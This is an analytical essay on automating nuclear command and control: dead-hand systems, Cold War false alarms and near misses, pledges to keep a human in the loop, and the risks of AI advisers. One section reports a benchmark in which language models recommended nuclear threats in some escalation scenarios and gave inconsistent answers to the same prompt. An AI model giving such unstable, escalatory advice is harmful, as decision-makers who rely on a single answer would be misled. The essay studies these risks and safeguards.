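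Killing the leadership would still take far fewer warheads than that, and the arsenals are changing again. New START has expired, and *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) cites an estimate that China will have about 1,500 warheads by 2035. But these changes are at least as good a reason to add command posts and communications links, which Hayes recommends on the basis of the figures.

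The case for an automatic launch system is stronger for a country with a small arsenal and fragile communications. Narang thinks it would not be irrational for Kim Jong Un to set up a dead hand, since North Korea could lose contact with its missile units very early in a war. Such countries probably also have the fewest resources to build and test an automatic system safely.

### Officers and machines

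An automatic system has some advantages over a human delegate. It has no ambitions, does not panic, and would not reinterpret its conditions for launch. Officers may read their instructions more broadly than the president intended. General Curtis LeMay, for example, told a presidential commission in 1957, when he was head of Strategic Air Command, that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

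A program given launch instructions would carry them out even when they no longer made sense. In the 1960s, a US plan called Furtherance provided, in certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that commanders could respond to one country without attacking the other, and could answer a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The existing rule apparently allowed for destroying a country that had not attacked. An officer might have seen that this made no sense and held back, but a program built from the same rule would have held back only if its designers had included the exception in advance.

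Programmers could write many such exceptions, and modern AI might handle situations that no rule covers. But nobody can test its judgment in a real nuclear war, and Carter's point that such a war is unpredictable applies to the people who write the rules as much as to those who carry them out.

Another objection is the risk of false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead of an attack. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense magazine, he was suspicious because there were so few missiles and the radars had not detected them. Software could easily check the radars. But doubting the alarm because there were so few missiles relied on a guess about how an enemy would behave. That guess could have been wrong, because an attack on the leadership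 alone might begin with only a few missiles.

Petrov's decision kept a false report from going up the chain of command, where other people would still have had to decide whether to launch. A fully automatic system would have no one to judge the report or make that decision. Seven commanders with predelegated authority are unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, but one faulty program could send the same mistaken order to every missile it controlled. Carter's concern about common-mode failure in sensors applies even more strongly to a machine that can launch missiles.

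### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was meant for retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz examine a more aggressive use, in which a government automates its weapons to win a confrontation it started. They take the idea from earlier work by Thomas Schelling, who also contributed to the 1987 book, though they do not cite that book. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader who hands the decision to a computer may be more convincing, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

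They tested this in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected such an attack. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed.

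| Participants | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to defy the threat | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 citizens, September 2023 | 12 percentage points higher | Lower: 20% were strongly opposed to defying it, against 11% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No difference (about 39% in both cases) | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

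The second experiment used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. In the third, each politician saw both versions in random order.

The politicians' answers are the hardest to explain. They were less willing to defy the automated threat even though they thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their own estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make retreat easier to justify to voters. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Schwartz and Horowitz's August 2026 article oversimplifies the results by stating without qualification that automated threats were more credible and made people readier to back down.

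All three experiments also removed the hardest practical problem, which is making the threat credible. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order and, in the automated version, that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove this, since it could be bluffing about the software or keeping a hidden override. The results are therefore modest evidence that an automated threat could help an aggressor if it were believed. They also suggest an uncomfortable incentive to build such a system, because fear of an accident, normally a reason not to, might make the threat more effective.

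### Cyber operations and other weapons

Feaver and Geers studied nuclear predelegation to ask whether military commanders should have similar authority in cyberspace. They cite Bracken's 1983 book and Blair's 1985 book on the nuclear history. In both cases, attacks are fast and often come as a surprise, and few political leaders understand the technology. Cyberattacks can move so quickly that even a commander with advance permission may be too slow, so some of the response has to be automatic.

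A missile's flight path reveals where it came from, while the source of a cyberattack can remain unknown for months. Most cyberattacks also do far less damage than a nuclear weapon, so a government has less reason to accept the risks of delegation. Feaver and Geers conclude that authority delegated in advance should mostly cover defense. After malicious code infected US military networks in 2008, the Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide without knowing for certain who was responsible. It could lift the ban if it proved unnecessary, but a counterattack on the wrong country would have been much harder to undo.

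The same reasoning applied to nuclear weapons in the 1950s. The case for predelegation was strongest for air-defense missiles, which had only a short time to hit approaching bombers and would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada. Even then, Eisenhower worried about the consequences for allies. He eventually, but reluctantly, accepted predelegation, and the authority later extended to offensive weapons. Feaver and Geers expect cyber authority to spread beyond defense even more easily, because cyber weapons are less destructive.

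Schwartz and Horowitz define an automated nuclear system as one that, once turned on, could launch without further human intervention. They cite the 2023 version of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a Pentagon directive on weapons in general. Under this definition, turning the system on does not count as controlling the launch. Perimeter does not meet the definition because the official in the bunker still had to act.

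AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that the US defense authorization act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop on nuclear decisions, and that the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a similar principle in 2024. Read literally, "a human in the loop" would allow Perimeter, which kept one official in the loop after all of that official's superiors were presumed dead.

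## Command organizations in a crisis and the meaning of human control

In a crisis, leaders set policy, but thousands of officers and crews carry it out through procedures the leaders barely know. In *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, Steinbruner (1986) explained why this gap would widen as a crisis worsened. In peacetime the armed forces put negative control first, and that had worked for more than twenty years. But a country that kept its peacetime rules in a severe crisis would risk losing its central command, which an enemy could disable with perhaps 1 to 5 percent of its own arsenal. The forces would therefore shift toward positive control. Alert plans set out part of this shift. The rest depends on how individual commanders react to events around them, and Steinbruner thought nobody could fully predict the effects.

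During the Middle East war of October 1973, US officials ordered an alert solely to send a secret diplomatic signal. They thought they could keep it from the public, but US forces cannot go on alert without the public finding out. Steinbruner thought this mistake showed how little the officials knew about what they were ordering. He considered the American system especially prone to such mistakes because it separates civilian from military authority and rarely keeps either kind of leader in office long enough to learn the other's work.

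### How precautions come to look like an attack

Blair wrote the 1987 book's chapter on alerts, "Alerting in Crisis and Conventional War", and returned to the subject for decades. The basic danger is that two governments can frighten each other into readiness for a war that neither wants:

1. One government fears a surprise attack, so it disperses its bombers, sends more submarines to sea and moves its leaders to shelters.
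2. The other government detects these moves. A country about to strike first would do the same things, to protect itself from retaliation.
3. The second government takes similar precautions and relaxes some of its peacetime controls.
4. Analysts on the first side see the new activity and cannot easily tell whether it is a reaction or part of a plan.
5. Both sides now have forces closer to launch, and each believes the other could destroy its command system within minutes. Waiting looks more dangerous to both.

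As early as 1957, a US national intelligence estimate acknowledged that American military and intelligence activities could provoke Soviet reactions that would look like signs of war. Steinbruner expected the flow of sensor data about the other side's forces to overwhelm normal diplomacy.

Leaders can stop this sequence at any step, but they need time to do so. Blair estimated in *De-alerting Strategic Forces* that after the Cold War the United States and Russia still kept about a third of their strategic arsenals ready to launch within minutes. Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) quotes his description of the decision process as "going to war by checklist". Blair wanted to take missiles off this status, but returning them to it in a crisis would look like preparation for an attack. New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear "De-Alerting" and Effective Decision Time* argues instead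 that if vulnerable command systems create the pressure to launch early, governments should make those systems sturdy enough for leaders to wait out an attack. This would ease the pressure at the fifth step without requiring anyone to put missiles back on alert.

Closer links between nuclear and conventional forces could make the sequence easier to start. The Pentagon plans to integrate the two command systems. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* warns that a government might then mistake a cyberattack on conventional operations for an attack on its nuclear arsenal.

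### October 1962

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched the records of the Cuban missile crisis for evidence of how well leaders controlled their forces. Hayes summarizes the incidents Sagan describes in *The Limits of Safety* (1993).

On October 26, Vandenberg Air Force Base in California fired an unarmed test missile while its crews were converting the other test missiles to carry nuclear warheads. Senior leaders had not ordered the launch and did not know about it. A Soviet observer who knew about the conversion could not have been sure that this missile was unarmed.

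The next day (or a day earlier, according to Hayes's slides), a U-2 reconnaissance plane collecting samples from Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace. The pilot was navigating by the stars, and the northern lights had hidden them. Soviet fighters took off to intercept the plane, which ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. The American fighters that went to escort it carried only nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for a final reconnaissance before an attack.

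On October 28, a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey, falsely reported a missile launch from Cuba. The station was part of an emergency network the military had set up during the crisis. Operators were running software that simulated a Cuban launch when a Soviet satellite appeared on the screen. Other radars that could have checked the report were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect a satellite. The alarm ended after the predicted impact time in Florida passed without an explosion.

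Steinbruner adds that the Navy was hunting Soviet submarines under its own rules of engagement, and that the committee managing the crisis in Washington did not know about this in advance. He doubts that the committee would have approved, given how tightly it controlled other operations.

### Did the safeguards work?

Sagan explained such incidents with the theory of "normal accidents", which the sociologist Charles Perrow had developed from studies of nuclear power and other industries. Parts of a complex system affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and trouble in a tightly coupled system spreads before anyone can stop it. A system with both properties will eventually have serious accidents, however careful its staff. Extra safeguards may help, but they also add complexity.

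Defenders of the nuclear command system reply that it had committed leaders, constant training, carefully screened personnel and several layers of checks. They argue that it was loosely coupled enough for people to catch mistakes, and that heightened attention made it even safer in a crisis. None of the incidents of 1962 led to an accidental launch.

The record of learning from mistakes favors Sagan's side of the dispute, because the military repeated several of them. In October 1973, Strategic Air Command again rushed to arm test missiles, and a reconnaissance plane again flew along the edge of Soviet airspace. In 1979, simulated data again produced a false alarm on live displays. This record is more revealing than the absence of an accidental launch, since both sides would expect such disasters to be rare.

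Layers of checks can also fail together. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. The warheads went without their required protection for 36 hours. Hayes lists six mistakes, from an unlabeled trailer to a navigator who inspected only one missile, which had no nuclear warhead. If six independent checks each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all six would fail together once in a trillion times. It is much more likely that the same lax habits had weakened all six, a human version of common-mode failure.

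But none of these incidents by itself came close to launching a weapon. The events of 1962 could have caused a war only if Soviet or American leaders had misread them and then chosen to attack. Steinbruner conceded that the uncontrolled actions of 1962 and 1973 did no major harm and may even have helped resolve the crises. He also warned against treating 1962 as a close guide to the 1980s, because neither superpower had yet fully developed its command organization. The incidents are stronger evidence that leaders did not know what their forces were doing than that the world narrowly escaped an accidental war.

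### What governments have promised about AI

All the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects their exact wording, which varies in important ways.

| Statement | What must remain human | Status |
|---|---|---|
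| Presidents Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Nonbinding political statement |
| Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for 2025 | "Positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Policy stated in US law |
| US report to members of the Nonproliferation Treaty, May 2026 | "Informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Executive branch policy |

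The statement by Biden and Xi covers the decision, and the American law covers what happens afterwards, so AI could write every assessment a president reads without breaching either. The 2026 report goes further because "informing" includes the work done before a decision. But an officer who forwards an AI summary without questioning it might count as a human in the loop. The Pentagon's 2012 definition does not resolve this, since it concerns operators who select and authorize targets for a weapon. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions, and Russia opposes putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them.

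US rules may change again. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), the president told the Pentagon in a June 5 memorandum to adopt advanced AI faster and gave it 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons.

Leaders give up little by promising that a human will make the final decision. AI Frontiers points out that authoritarian leaders are especially reluctant to hand over consequential decisions, and that only the chairman of China's Central Military Commission can order a nuclear launch. These leaders have much less reason to object to AI that advises them.

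### When AI advises and a human decides

Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a human at the last step is not enough. He describes a president's decision as the end of a process that draws on many systems, including more than 100 NC3 systems owned by the Air Force. If an analyst used a language model to summarize reports of troop movements, and a planner copied the summary into a larger assessment, the president's advisers might never learn that AI had shaped it. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

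Such a system could weaken human control through automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Shanahan expects stress, ambiguity and lack of time to make it worse. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 offer some reassurance, because officers doubted their screens and checked with the sensor sites. But no radar can check an AI assessment of what an enemy intends. To challenge such an assessment, an officer would need the original intelligence and enough time to read it.

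AI could also speed up a crisis until people have to rely on it to keep up. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that human control would be meaningful under those conditions. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues the opposite. A president today may have only a few minutes to choose, and software that estimated the military effects and civilian casualties of different options might allow a more careful decision. This is a fair argument, because a president with so little time could not consult experts at length anyway. But the benefit depends on leaders using the time saved to think. If rivals use AI to act faster, or commanders start to expect quicker answers, that time will disappear.

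A third problem is that someone has to choose which options the president sees. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure menus of possible responses. Human planners also narrow the choices, and the Cold War president expected only four retaliatory options. But planners could spend years reviewing those four, and a president could ask an adviser why a fifth was missing. If software composed the menu during a crisis, nobody would have reviewed it beforehand, and the president could not choose a peaceful option that it left out.

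### What language models recommend

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested what eight language models would advise. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about escalation in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear program, and whether to build nuclear weapons. They varied the country making the decision and added sentences that raised the pressure, producing 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in total.

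In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. They chose a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of responses, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of responses.

The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated the same prompt:

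| Model | Same answer in all five runs | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

This inconsistency would be easy to miss. A president can hear human advisers disagree, but a single answer from a model doesn't show that it might have answered differently. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of recommending a nuclear option for a particular prompt. An officer who asked once would usually get a non-nuclear answer, but asking five times would give about a 67 percent chance of at least one nuclear recommendation (1 − 0.8⁵).

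Part of the variation came from the test itself, because the researchers used a setting that allows randomness and shuffled the options each time. Engineers could make the answers more repeatable, but that would not improve them. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of responses.

The country a model advised affected its choices more than the added pressure did. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, whereas the sentences that added pressure raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The difference between countries may reflect actual policy rather than bias, since some governments plan to threaten nuclear use earlier than others.

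Multiple-choice questions are a poor imitation of a crisis, partly because the models could not request more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions. Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to human experts, so the results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive or less consistent than people. They used only English prompts, and developers have since released newer models. The benchmark is good evidence that a single answer from these models is an unreliable guide to what they would recommend. It provides no evidence about automation bias, because it did not measure whether anyone would follow the advice.

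### Reviews, second opinions and reliability figures

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its nuclear systems might allow accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use. Earlier reviewers could assume that equipment mostly behaves as designed and that engineers can test it adequately. Reviewers of AI would have to question both assumptions and also examine the intelligence and planning software around NC3.

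Such reviews address a weakness that Sagan identified, which is that organizations struggle to learn from accidents they keep secret. Their value would depend on whether reviewers could see classified systems, question commanders and return after major software changes. Shanahan would also require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure takes less work than a full review, and advisers would at least know which claims to check. It would not catch an AI error that had passed through several reports before reaching the analyst.

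A declaration by Nobel laureates, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, calls for longer decision times and for at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The second person could stop a reckless president. But two people who rely on the same AI summary may make the same mistake, so the second person would be a better check if they had separate advisers and access to the original evidence.

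Any review also needs accurate measurements. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 instruction on how US Strategic Command estimates the reliability of its weapons. Planners calculate the chance that a weapon will reach its target without including the chance that its crew will receive a valid order and carry it out. In Hayes's hypothetical example, the weapon works 90 percent of the time and the crew receives and executes the order 85 percent of the time, so the combined chance is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent.

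The omission may simply reflect planners' interest in how a weapon will perform once a crew has acted on an order. Estimating the 85 percent is the harder problem. The instruction uses exercises to rate one set of radio links to missile sites, with green at 99 percent connectivity and red below 96 percent. But in a nuclear war, explosions would disrupt radio signals, aircraft would move out of range and backup generators would run out of fuel. Carter made this argument in the 1987 book and concluded that connectivity would change from moment to moment and that no single probability could usefully describe it.

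Hayes fears that precise figures could give a president false confidence and encourage nuclear use. The instruction is evidence of how the military calculates reliability, but not of what presidents see or how they react, so his fear is plausible but unproven. His warning about measurement is better supported and applies directly to AI. A program's record in peacetime exercises would be a poor guide to its performance in a nuclear war.

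### Where the nuclear comparison fails

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative points to one important difference between the technologies, which is that commercial firms are driving AI's development, largely outside direct government control. The difference in how people use them matters as much for human control. Nuclear forces have a small, heavily drilled hierarchy, a single legitimate source of orders, and a rare, unmistakable act that requires authorization. A company's AI agents may take thousands of small actions a day on behalf of many people, none comparable to a launch. Requiring human approval for every step would remove most of the reason for using the agents, but if only the last step required approval, people would often be unsure which step that was.

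Safeguards are easier to test in ordinary uses of AI than in nuclear command, because ordinary uses fail often and most of the failures are survivable. Developers can measure error rates and check whether a safeguard works. Nuclear commanders have to judge their safeguards mostly from exercises and near misses.
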